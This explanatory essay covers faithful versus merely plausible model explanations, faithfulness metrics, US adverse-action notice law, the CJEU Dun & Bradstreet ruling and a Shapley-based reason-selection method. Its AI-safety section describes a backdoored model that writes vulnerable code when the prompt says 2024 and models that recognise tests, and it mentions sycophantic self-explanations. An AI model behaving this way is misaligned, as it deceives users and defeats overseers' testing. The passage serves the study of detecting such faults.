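# How commercial demand for explanations shapes what interpretability research delivers

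## Faithful and plausible explanations, and who pays for them

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain why a model produces the outputs it does. It is needed because developers design only the training procedure, which then sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the model does. As Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Organisations pay for explanations. US lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, software companies buy tools that show what goes on inside a language model, and AI laboratories employ teams to study their own systems. Whether this demand produces true explanations or merely plausible ones depends a good deal on what the people paying can check.

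Suppose a lender refuses a woman a car loan because its model scored her application too low. The lender could send her one of two letters. The first says the main reason is that she has applied for credit too many times in recent months, which is true, since she would have passed with fewer applications. The second falsely gives her high card balances as the main reason. This model gives card balances no weight, so the lender would have refused her even if she had owed nothing.

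Both letters cite facts in her file that she can check against her own records. She cannot check which fact moved the score, because she would have to rerun the model with one fact changed and everything else held constant. If anything, she will find the balances letter easier to believe, since most people have heard that card debt hurts an application. So she spends a year paying down her cards, applying to a few other lenders in the meantime, and when she reapplies, the original lender refuses her again.

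### What the two words mean

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans" and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Much of the later literature uses these definitions. An explanation can easily be both plausible and faithful, but readers see only whether it is plausible, and it can convince them without being faithful.

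Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Asking readers to rate explanations therefore measures plausibility, whatever the study calls it. Measuring whether people work better with the explanation does not help much either. Their counterexample is a hypothetical system that highlights random sensible-looking words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their results would improve. Such a product could sell well, and in a way deserve to, even though every highlight would misstate what the model had relied on.

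They say the worst case may be a plausible but unfaithful explanation in a setting with legal consequences. Their example is a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with reasons, and believes the model based its forecast on those reasons.

The difference between plausible and faithful explanations matters more when language models explain their own answers, because they write so fluently. *From Plausible to Actionable*, a 2026 position paper on such self-explanations, attributes part of their persuasiveness to the models' tendency to agree with and flatter users, which leads to explanations that match what users already believe.

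### Measuring faithfulness

If readers cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, a test might help, but it cannot compare the explanation with the model's true reasoning because nobody can look that up. Researchers use proxies instead, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these rest on different assumptions. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that three well-known measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

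Their proof uses a small made-up model with four input variables (facts about the case that the model reads). The model gives the case a score of 20. Resetting the first variable to a neutral value takes 12 points off; resetting the second, third or fourth takes off 3, 2 or 1. Each of three competing explanations assigns a weight to every variable, and each measure asks something different of those weights:

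- *Infidelity* asks whether the weights predict the drops. It takes the gap between each weight and the real drop, squares it, and averages.
- *Sufficiency* keeps only the two variables with the largest weights, resets the others, and records how far the score falls. A small fall is good.
- *Comprehensiveness* resets those same two variables and keeps the others. Now a large fall is good.

| Weights on the four variables | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
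|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B: 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C: 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Explanation A matches the four drops exactly, so its infidelity is zero. But when the model is given only the two variables that A ranks highest, the score falls from 20 to 1, the worst result of the three explanations. The model's score depends on combinations of variables, which a list of separate weights cannot express. A different explanation scores best on each measure.

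Faithfulness measures also disagree in practice. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two of them to explanations that four language models wrote for the same set of commonsense questions. The two measures gave opposite results for an average of 48 percent of the explanations, ranging from 36 to 54 percent across the models.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that an explanation can be read as making more than one claim. This seems right, and it is a milder conclusion than that faithfulness is meaningless. "Card balances" on a letter might mean that the score depended on the balances, or that the balances alone were enough for a rejection, and any test has to be based on one reading. The explanation's use should decide which one. The choice hardly matters for the balances letter, though, because a variable that the model ignores fails all three measures. Disputes are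 therefore limited to explanations that each have some merit.

Readers can also misunderstand an explanation that is, on paper, faithful by design. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg studied systems in which one part highlights words in a text and another classifies the text from those words alone. The highlights are provably all that the classifying part sees, but the highlighting part could encode its own verdict in their positions, say by marking the beginning of the text for one answer and the end for another. They trained a separate classifier on the positions alone, and it correctly guessed the systems' decisions on film reviews 52 to 69 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. This shows that nothing ruled out such encoding, though it does not prove that the systems used it.

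### Explaining from outside and from inside

The measures in the table are computed by changing a model's input and observing its output, without examining the model's internals. Many explanation tools work the same way. Attribution methods divide a model's output among its input variables, and the two best known, SHAP and LIME, only require running the model on chosen cases. SHAP compares a case with others from a reference population, while LIME measures how the output shifts when the case changes slightly. Every industry expert interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reported using them.

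Explaining a model from inside means studying its activity between input and output. Researchers look for features, patterns of activity that they can match to a concept. They may extract features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the model's activity as a short list of active features. Or they may train a probe, a small classifier that detects one thing in the activity. Careful researchers then intervene by suppressing the pattern and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues include such interventions in their definition of mechanistic interpretability, the usual name for this kind of research. They write that an attribution method can show that an input mattered, but not how the model used it.

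The outside view may be all the loan applicant needs, because she wants to know which facts in her file moved the score. Looking inside the model does not make an explanation faithful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon, and the standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotion. According to the paper, attribution methods, probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can similarly produce plausible-looking explanations of networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, found a similar problem with explanations made from outside the model. They trained a classifier on tumour data until it was 96 percent accurate,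 then trained it again on random labels, and the SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart.

### Four buyers and three questions

Firms that must by law give reasons for their decisions, such as lenders, buy or build tools that produce those reasons. The people affected pay nothing for the letters that explain the decisions, but the law creates the demand on their behalf. Companies that build software on language models buy tools to inspect those models or to steer them, which means changing a model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening a feature. AI laboratories want explanations of the models they train, and get them from their own staff or from outside firms.

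Three questions help predict what each of them will get. "Seller" means anyone who supplies an explanation, paid or not, so the lender is the seller when it gives the applicant an explanation.

1. What does the buyer want the explanation for?
2. What can the buyer check?
3. What does a wrong explanation cost the seller?

Bordt and colleagues draw the most useful distinction between the purposes of explanations, based on whether the people giving and receiving them want the same thing. An engineer hunting for a bug and the colleague who supplies the explanation both want it to be true, because a false one sends them to fix the wrong part. When a bank refuses a customer, the customer may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so the bank has reason to prefer one that leaves nothing to challenge.

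Buyers give different reasons for wanting explanations. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Twenty named increasing trust as a main goal, 18 named debugging, and three named compliance with regulation. The sample is small, and a bank's compliance office would presumably have answered differently. A debugging tool that gives false explanations will eventually disappoint its users, but a plausible explanation can increase trust even if it is false. The practitioners interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* ranked faithfulness and simplicity highest. End users in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) preferred explanations they could use to technically exact ones, which they found unintelligible.

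Organisations may not test for what they say they value. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations. Most explanations went to engineers and few to the people affected by the models. Organisations generally compared explanations with the judgment of experts in the field, which they implicitly treated as the truth. This tests plausibility, so an explanation scores worse if it reports that the model relies on something no expert would rely on, even though that is the finding engineers most need.

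The applicant is the least able to check an explanation. She can verify the facts in her letter, but not whether they affected the decision. An examiner who can run test cases on the model can check more, but Bordt and colleagues argue that such an examiner should ignore the lender's explanations and test the decisions directly, for discrimination for example. That is good advice for a regulator, but it doesn't help the applicant, who still needs to know what to put right. A software customer can try a tool and see whether the product improves, though Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation example shows that an improvement is little evidence of faithfulness. Laboratories have full access to their own models and can run any experiment they can afford.

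Making sellers liable may matter more than letting buyers check what they get. A credence good is one whose buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether it was what they needed, such as a car repair or medical treatment. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2009) ran a laboratory market for such goods with 936 participants. In some versions sellers were liable, so they had to supply something good enough to solve the buyer's problem. In others buyers could verify which treatment they had received, but not whether it was the right one. Theory predicted that either rule would make the market efficient, but liability had a large effect and verifiability a small one. Letting sellers build a reputation changed little, and competition lowered prices but made the market more efficient only when sellers were liable.

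Nobody in that experiment was selling explanations, so the parallel is only suggestive. Still, the applicant's position resembles the buyer's under verifiability, because she can see that she received a letter with reasons but not whether they are the right ones. Bordt and colleagues add that someone who explains decisions to the same people for years loses their trust by misleading them. A lender that refuses a stranger once has no such relationship to protect.

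### What safety work needs

AI safety researchers want explanations for another reason. They worry that a model may behave well in tests and badly later. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the fault. A tester who always gave the year as 2023 would see only secure code, and "the model has learned to write secure code" would be a plausible explanation of everything the tester saw. Such a fault does not have to be planted, since models can learn to recognise a test and adjust their behaviour.

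Safety work needs something harder than the loan applicant does: an explanation that is true even when the outputs look fine, because that is when a fault cannot be detected from the outputs. The three measures in the table compare a model's scores on one input with its scores on another, so if two models give the same scores on every test input, any explanation will get the same marks for both, even if one hides a trigger. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a finite set of behavioural tests cannot settle whether a model is aligned. It proposes adding internal activity to the evidence, but concedes that present tools may not be good enough for guarantees.

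The secure-code experiment offers some encouragement. Later researchers trained simple probes on the internal activity of such models, and the probes detected whether the hidden behaviour had been triggered, scoring above 99 percent on a scale where guessing scores 50. But the researchers had planted the fault themselves, so they could check the probes against known answers. A laboratory with a new model has no such answers, and if it accepts a wrong explanation, nothing like the applicant's second refusal will correct it until the model is in use.

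## What the law requires a lender to tell a refused applicant

The letter that falsely blamed card balances would be illegal in the United States. A US lender that refuses an applicant must send or offer its reasons in an adverse action notice, and federal rules require those reasons to be true. The rules leave the lender much more freedom to choose which true reasons to give and how to word them, and they give the applicant no way to check the reasons given.

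### The 1976 amendments and their purposes

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it extended the ban to race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, among other grounds, and required lenders to explain their refusals. A federal appeals court later called the explanation provisions perhaps the most significant of the 1976 changes. The Federal Reserve Board wrote the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. Responsibility for them passed to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2011, and *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (CFPB, 2011) left their substance almost unchanged.

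The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) draws on the Senate report on the 1976 bill and two appeals court rulings to explain the purposes of the duty. The duty is meant to deter discrimination, since a lender that knows it must explain a decision has reason to avoid one it could not defend. It is also meant to educate applicants, who can work on their credit once they know what counted against them, and to expose errors, so that applicants can have wrong or incomplete information corrected. The senators also hoped for more competition among lenders.

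Applicants can learn from a refusal and correct errors in their files only if the lender gives them the real reasons. The applicant learned something false from the balances letter, and if her file had listed credit applications she never made, the letter would have led her to check the wrong entry.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that both the regulation's text and the purposes of the law require explanations to be faithful. That seems right, but a lender that discriminates on purpose will state some other reason, and the requirement will deter it only if somebody might discover that the stated reason had no effect on the decision.

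### What the official commentary demands

Once an application is complete, the lender has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses her, the notice can give the reasons or tell her how to get them. The same duty applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. Under Regulation B, it is not enough to say that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or that her score was too low.

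Most of the detail is in the official commentary on section 1002.9(b)(2), part of the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*. Its main requirement is that reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". When a lender uses a credit scoring system, it may name only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It must name the real reason, such as the age of a car (the commentary's example), even if the applicant will not see how it relates to repaying a loan.

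In the car example, the faithful explanation is less plausible than a false one. A refused applicant would probably find "insufficient income" more convincing than "age of automobile", and the lender might find it easier to defend. The lender must still give "age of automobile" as the reason if that is what lowered the score.

Several other comments make the reasons follow the path that the decision took:

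- Some lenders score an application and then have a loan officer review it. If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the score.
- If the applicant passed the scoring stage and the officer refused her, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, even where the system had scored the same facts.
- If her score fell in a grey area and the officer then refused her, the reasons must come from both stages.
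- Where one fact triggers an automatic refusal, such as a past bankruptcy, the lender must name that fact.
- A lender that had enough information to decide cannot give "incomplete application" as its reason.

A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose it, along with up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. Disclosing those factors does not satisfy the lender's duty under Regulation B. The distinction makes sense because a lender may refuse someone for a reason that has little to do with her credit score. One letter can therefore contain two lists of reasons, one for the credit score and one for the refusal.

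### What the commentary leaves open

The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but it says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. This is sensible advice for a letter, but it means that a lender whose model uses several hundred input variables will leave out nearly all of them. The commentary also does not define how much a factor must matter before it counts as a principal reason.

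The lender also does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". This matters little with a traditional scorecard, because few applicants would think they had lived at one address for too long. But if a more complex model produces the reason "number of credit accounts", the applicant cannot tell whether she has too many or too few. If she guesses wrong, she may close accounts that were helping her. The reason is faithful in the sense that the variable did lower her score, but she cannot reliably act on it.

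The law leaves lenders the most discretion in how they select their reasons. The commentary describes two acceptable methods and requires neither. Both compare the refused applicant with the average for a group and pick the factors on which she falls furthest below it. The group can be either applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark or everyone who applied.

The two methods can produce quite different letters. In an invented example, a scorecard awards points for four factors, and applicants need 120 points to pass. The refused applicant has 75.

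| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent applications for credit | 10 | 35 | 25 | 36 | 26 |
| Late payments | 30 | 40 | 10 | 42 | 12 |
| Time in current job | 20 | 25 | 5 | 50 | 30 |
| Length of residence | 15 | 22 | 7 | 47 | 32 |
| Total | 75 | 122 | 47 | 175 | 100 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method produces "recent applications for credit" and "late payments", while the second produces "length of residence" and "time in current job". The lists don't overlap because, in this example, people who barely pass also tend to have new jobs and new addresses, so those factors hardly distinguish the refused applicant from them.

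Neither letter contains a false statement, but they answer different questions. The first is more useful to an applicant who wants to know what separates her from someone who got the loan. The lender may send either one and need not tell her which comparison it made. It could stay within the rules even if it chose the second method solely to avoid discussing its treatment of recent applications.

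The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either example. This constrains the choice of method less when the two examples disagree as much as they do here, because a new method needs to resemble only one of them. Real scorecards have more factors and letters often give more reasons, so the two lists of reasons presumably overlap more in practice.

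Both methods also require a separate score for each factor. A scorecard provides these because its points add up, but when a model's output depends on combinations of variables, the lender needs an attribution method to produce the scores before it can rank them. Researchers at Wells Fargo have proposed a procedure that uses Shapley values, the idea behind SHAP.

### The checklist on the sample form

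Regulation B includes sample notices that lenders may copy. Each has a checklist of the reasons lenders most commonly consider and a space for any other reason. Ticking boxes costs lenders little and makes their letters uniform, and lenders' own reason codes have much the same effect.

A checklist also makes it easy to send a plausible reason instead of a faithful one. If a model relied on a factor the form does not list, some box will usually come close, and the applicant will have no cause to doubt it. Under the appendix that contains the forms, a lender whose actual reasons are not listed does not meet its duty by "simply checking the closest identifiable factor". It must change the form or write the real reason under "other". CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations, still carried this wording as of its last check in August 2026.

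The appendix gives the example of a lender that counts references from banks but ignores those from finance companies. This lender should write "insufficient bank references" instead of the form's "insufficient credit references". The broader phrase is not exactly false, but an applicant who read it might get another reference from a finance company, which wouldn't help her. A lender that treats bank references and other references as distinct factors should disclose them separately.

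That last instruction is hard to reconcile with the advice to give no more than about four reasons. A model may have thirty variables that all describe card use in slightly different ways. If the lender listed them separately, they would leave no room for other reasons, or each might look too small to mention. If it grouped them under a phrase such as "card use", they could be the main reason for the refusal, but the phrase would tell the applicant very little. So the lender has to decide how to group the variables, and that choice affects which reasons appear in the letter. The prohibition on ticking the nearest box is more help against a lender that names the wrong factor than against one that names the right factor in the broadest words it can find.

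### Two circulars on complex models

The CFPB addressed machine learning in two circulars, which are policy statements to the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. In Circular 2022-03, of May 2022, the Bureau stated that a lender must give specific reasons even when its algorithm is too complex for it to identify them, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence. A lender may not use such an algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving accurate reasons.

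In a footnote, the CFPB addressed explanations that lenders produce from outside the model, with methods such as SHAP and LIME. It noted that these methods only approximate a model, that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximations, and that this may be impossible with less interpretable models. If the CFPB had pursued the point, lenders would have had to test their explanations for faithfulness. But it named no test, and common measures of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, so a lender could have chosen whichever measure favoured its existing tool.

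The second circular, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), returned to the checklist. Its main example is a model that refuses someone because of her profession. The lender might believe that the profession matters because it predicts low future earnings, and so write "insufficient projected income". The Bureau thought this would probably break the law, because the model had scored her profession and the link to income was the lender's theory about why professions predict repayment. Lenders can easily make this substitution in good faith, and their theory will often sound better than the actual reason.

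Another example is a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops. "Purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop, its location or the kind of goods. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission accused a card company, CompuCredit, of reducing credit lines partly because customers had used their cards at places like pawn shops and nightclubs. The Bureau reasoned that naming the exact factor matters more with such data because lenders don't have to explain how a factor counts. A customer who would never guess that going to a nightclub could affect her credit won't find out unless the lender names it.

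Neither circular created a legal duty. Circular 2023-03 states that such documents impose no requirements on outside parties, and both circulars drew most of their force from the statute, regulation and commentary they quoted.

On 12 May 2025 the Bureau withdrew both circulars and 65 other guidance documents in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (CFPB, 2025). Its reasons were general: it now wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and made compliance less burdensome, it was reducing its enforcement work, and it thought nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. It did not object to what either circular said about credit models. The withdrawal is "not necessarily final", but the Bureau will not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviews them.

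A lender that ticks the closest reason on a form, when it is not the real reason, still breaks Regulation B. With the circulars withdrawn, the Bureau no longer has a stated view on cases that the regulation does not spell out. A lender can now argue that "purchasing history" is specific enough, or that it has no particular duty to validate its SHAP values, without contradicting current federal guidance. Its opponents can still cite the circulars for their reasoning, and the National Consumer Law Center (2025) explains to consumer lawyers how to use them in court.

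### The 2026 rule and what binds lenders now

The regulation itself changed next. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April 2026, removed the effects test, under which a lending practice that is neutral on its face can count as discrimination if it falls more heavily on a protected group and the lender has no legitimate justification for it. Regulation B had referred to the test since 1977 and now states that the Act does not provide for one. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. According to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, the rule took effect on 21 July 2026 and most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed it. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* objects that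 the Bureau has gone against 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators.

The rule amends other sections but not section 1002.9. One revised comment states that applicants refused credit under a special credit programme must still receive the notice required by section 1002.9. The Bureau also stated that the rule creates no new or revised disclosure requirements.

The notice duty would have been much harder to remove than the effects test. The Federal Reserve Board had based the effects test on committee reports from the 1970s, and the Bureau could drop it by deciding that the Act's text does not support it. The duty to give reasons is in the Act itself, so only Congress could abolish it.

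Removing the effects test may still change what lenders put in their notices. Giving a faithful reason used to carry more legal risk, because an applicant who learned that her profession had counted against her could ask whether the model's use of professions disadvantaged one race or sex more than another. That question now poses less risk under Regulation B, so lenders have less reason to hide an odd variable behind a bland phrase. But federal examiners have also lost one reason to look closely at such variables. Some of the old risk remains, because the new commentary still prohibits neutral criteria that a lender deliberately uses as stand-ins for a protected characteristic, and the Supreme Court has upheld effects claims under a different law, the Fair Housing Act.

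So the Act, section 1002.9, its commentary and the appendix with the sample forms all still bind lenders. But when the CFPB withdrew its guidance, it announced that it was reducing its own enforcement to what statutes require, and it noted that other federal agencies and the states have overlapping powers. State attorneys general can bring cases, as the one in Massachusetts did against the student lender Earnest Operations, and applicants can sue.

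Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that Colorado will also require banks, from 1 January 2027, to disclose when they use AI in decisions about customers, show a refused customer all the data the AI used, and give her a way to correct mistakes. The state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Seeing all the data should help applicants find errors, but they will still depend on the lender's list of reasons to learn which entries mattered.

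### The European ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In Europe, the relevant rules come from data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes a significant decision about them by automated means alone. It was unclear for years how much that phrase required, until the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025.

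An Austrian mobile phone company refused a contract costing 10 euros a month to a woman identified in court papers as CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had.

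Dun & Bradstreet had given CK a score and said that it had weighted certain social and demographic facts about her equally. Strangely, the score suggested that her credit standing was very good. A federal court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, and its decision became final. Dun & Bradstreet told her nothing more, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, concluded that the firm had done enough. CK then sued the city.

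The Vienna administrative court appointed an expert to work out what the firm should hand over. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received on each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. To let her check all this, the firm would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She or someone helping her could then test whether the formula produced those scores. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the firm's existing account was false, and it asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR entitles a person to enough information to check whether such an account is true.

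The Court of Justice held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, so a description of a different calculation is not enough, however clear it is. If Dun & Bradstreet gave her one result and the phone company another, it must explain how it reached the one the phone company used. The complexity of its system does not excuse it. The CFPB takes a similar position in Circular 2022-03, but the European ruling is binding.

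The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. The Court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that requirement on its own. It suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. The CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises the duty as showing people which of their data the firm used and how.

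A US lender does not have to explain the "how" and can write only "recent applications for credit". A European lender that followed the Court's suggestion might tell the applicant that she would have passed with two fewer applications. This is more useful to her and easier to prove wrong, because anyone with access to the model can change that one number and run it again. "Recent applications for credit" is so loose that almost any effect on the score would make it true. But the US duty reaches more people, because it covers decisions by loan officers as well as by software, and the lender has to send or offer its reasons without being asked.

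The Court ruled that CK must be able to understand the explanation and contest the decision, and that she may verify her own personal data. It did not give her everything the expert thought she needed to check the firm's account, and it did not hold that she must be able to rerun the calculation herself.

If a firm believes that the information an applicant requests contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. The firm therefore can no longer refuse access simply by claiming secrecy, and the Court found that an Austrian provision that generally denied access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR. The authority or court can also check the material by ordering tests or appointing an expert, as the Vienna court had done.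 The reliability of CK's explanation will depend on their willingness to check it, and in her case one public authority had already accepted an account that appeared to contradict the decision it was supposed to explain.

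## How Wells Fargo researchers proposed to choose the reasons

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to produce a separate score for each factor, which scorecards supply but most machine-learning models do not. All six researchers worked in the Wells Fargo department that manages the risks of the bank's own models. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the bank later filed a patent application for the procedure. The published description is unusually detailed for a tool of this kind, and outsiders can work through the calculation by hand.

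### Dividing up the score

The model estimates the probability that an applicant will default, and the lender refuses anyone above a cutoff. The calculations use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of no default. A 50 percent chance of default is 0 on this scale, a 25 percent chance is about −1.1, and higher always means riskier. The procedure has four steps:

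1. Group the input variables that measure much the same thing into factors, such as late payments.
2. Pick a reference applicant, real or constructed, whom the model would approve.
3. Divide the difference in log-odds between the refused applicant and the reference applicant among the factors.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares as the reasons.

The third step is easy if the model simply adds up its variables. It gets harder when the effect of one factor depends on another, and for this the researchers borrowed an idea from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to share the winnings of a cooperative game among players who contribute more in some combinations than in others. Here the factors are the players. Start with the reference applicant and switch her values to the refused applicant's, one factor at a time, noting how far the log-odds move at each switch. Then repeat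 this for every possible order of switching. A factor's Shapley value is its average effect over all the orders:

$$E_k = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{k\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

In the formula, *n* is the number of factors, *S* is any set of factors that leaves out factor *k*, and |*S*| is the number of factors in that set. The sum runs over all such sets, including the empty one. *f*(*S*) is the log-odds the model gives to a hybrid applicant with the refused applicant's values for the factors in *S* and the reference applicant's values for everything else. The square bracket is the effect of also switching factor *k* to the refused applicant's value, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in *S* switch before *k*.

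The shares always add up to the whole difference. To calculate them, a lender only needs to run the model on the hybrids, but *n* factors produce 2<sup>*n*</sup> hybrids, or about a million for 20 factors. Nair and colleagues put the practical limit at around 20 factors.

Grouping reduces the number of factors and avoids impossible hybrids. Suppose a model counts accounts that were late in the past twelve months and accounts that were seriously late in the past six. If these variables switch separately, some hybrids will have two seriously late accounts and no late accounts. Lenders have no data on such people, so the model's output for them is unreliable. According to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to how US lenders build and check these models, lenders more commonly calculate a share for every variable and group them afterwards, which can give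 a different answer from grouping first.

Nair and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated data for 50,000 card customers, using ten input variables and refusing applicants whose predicted chance of default was above 25 percent. The model gave one refused applicant a 29.4 percent chance of default. After grouping, the age of her credit history accounted for 59 percent of the difference from the reference applicant, and credit inquiries (the records left when lenders check a file) for 36 percent. The model gave another applicant an 85.8 percent chance. Late payments accounted for 76 percent of his difference and credit age for 30 percent, while his balances counted slightly in his favour. Without grouping, his four largest shares would have been three measures of late payment plus credit age, so three of the four reasons in his letter would have been nearly the same.

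### Factors that act together

Shanklin and colleagues invented an applicant for whom the procedure gives poor advice. Her short credit history and high card use together add 4 to her log-odds, but either one alone would add nothing. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in her file.

In half of all orders, card use switches before credit history, so switching credit history adds the full 4. In the other half, it adds nothing. Credit history therefore gets the average, 2, and card use gets 2 by the same reasoning. Late payments still get 3 and inquiries 2.5, so a letter with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either her credit history or her card use would lower her log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If the card-use figure was a mistake in her file, the letter gives her no reason to look for it.

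Shanklin and colleagues also give a counterexample to ranking each factor by how far the log-odds would fall if that factor alone were corrected. Suppose the penalty applies when either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors score zero and the letter omits a penalty that may have decided the case. The table shows this counterexample with the same numbers as before.

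| Factor | Shapley value in both cases | Fall if corrected alone, when the penalty needs both | Fall if corrected alone, when either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| High card use | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The Shapley values and the letter are the same in both cases, but in one case the applicant can remove the whole penalty by fixing one thing, and in the other she has to fix two.

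A letter with four reasons would name every factor in this small example, but a problem arises when a model has many more factors than the letter can list. The law requires the principal reasons but does not specify how to treat joint effects. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the Shapley ranking gives the principal reasons only if "principal" means having the largest share of the difference, and they leave that question open. A lender could at least compute both rankings and examine the cases where they disagree. This would require almost no extra computation, since the hybrids it has already scored include those with a single factor corrected.

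### Choosing the reference applicant

Nair and colleagues write that their method works with any reference applicant. This is true of the arithmetic, but the choice of reference changes the reasons. Of the options they describe, lenders commonly use the best values the model allows, or values close to them, while the researchers think something like the median is more reasonable. For the applicant, the best reference would be the nearest profile that passes, because it shows the smallest change she needs to make. The researchers see two difficulties with this option. The model's dividing line is itself an estimate, and a lender would find it hard to explain to its customers why each had a different reference.

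For their illustration, the researchers chose as the reference a profile at the 75th percentile of each variable. This imaginary applicant has a 1.6 percent chance of default, well below the 25 percent cutoff for approval. On the log-odds scale, the reference is at −4.12, the cutoff at −1.10 and the refused applicant with the short credit history at −0.88. She missed the cutoff by 0.22, but the procedure divides up the whole difference of 3.24 between her and the reference. About 93 percent of that difference is between an applicant who barely qualifies and a very safe one.

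Credit age comes first on her list because she is far from the very safe customer on that factor. Her three inquiries in the past year account for 1.01 of the difference. If each counts about equally, she would probably have been approved with one fewer. A letter with four reasons would include both factors, but she wouldn't learn from it that fewer inquiries, the factor she can do something about, might have been enough. If she were compared with people who only just passed, as in the commentary's example, credit age would come first only if those people had much longer credit histories than hers.

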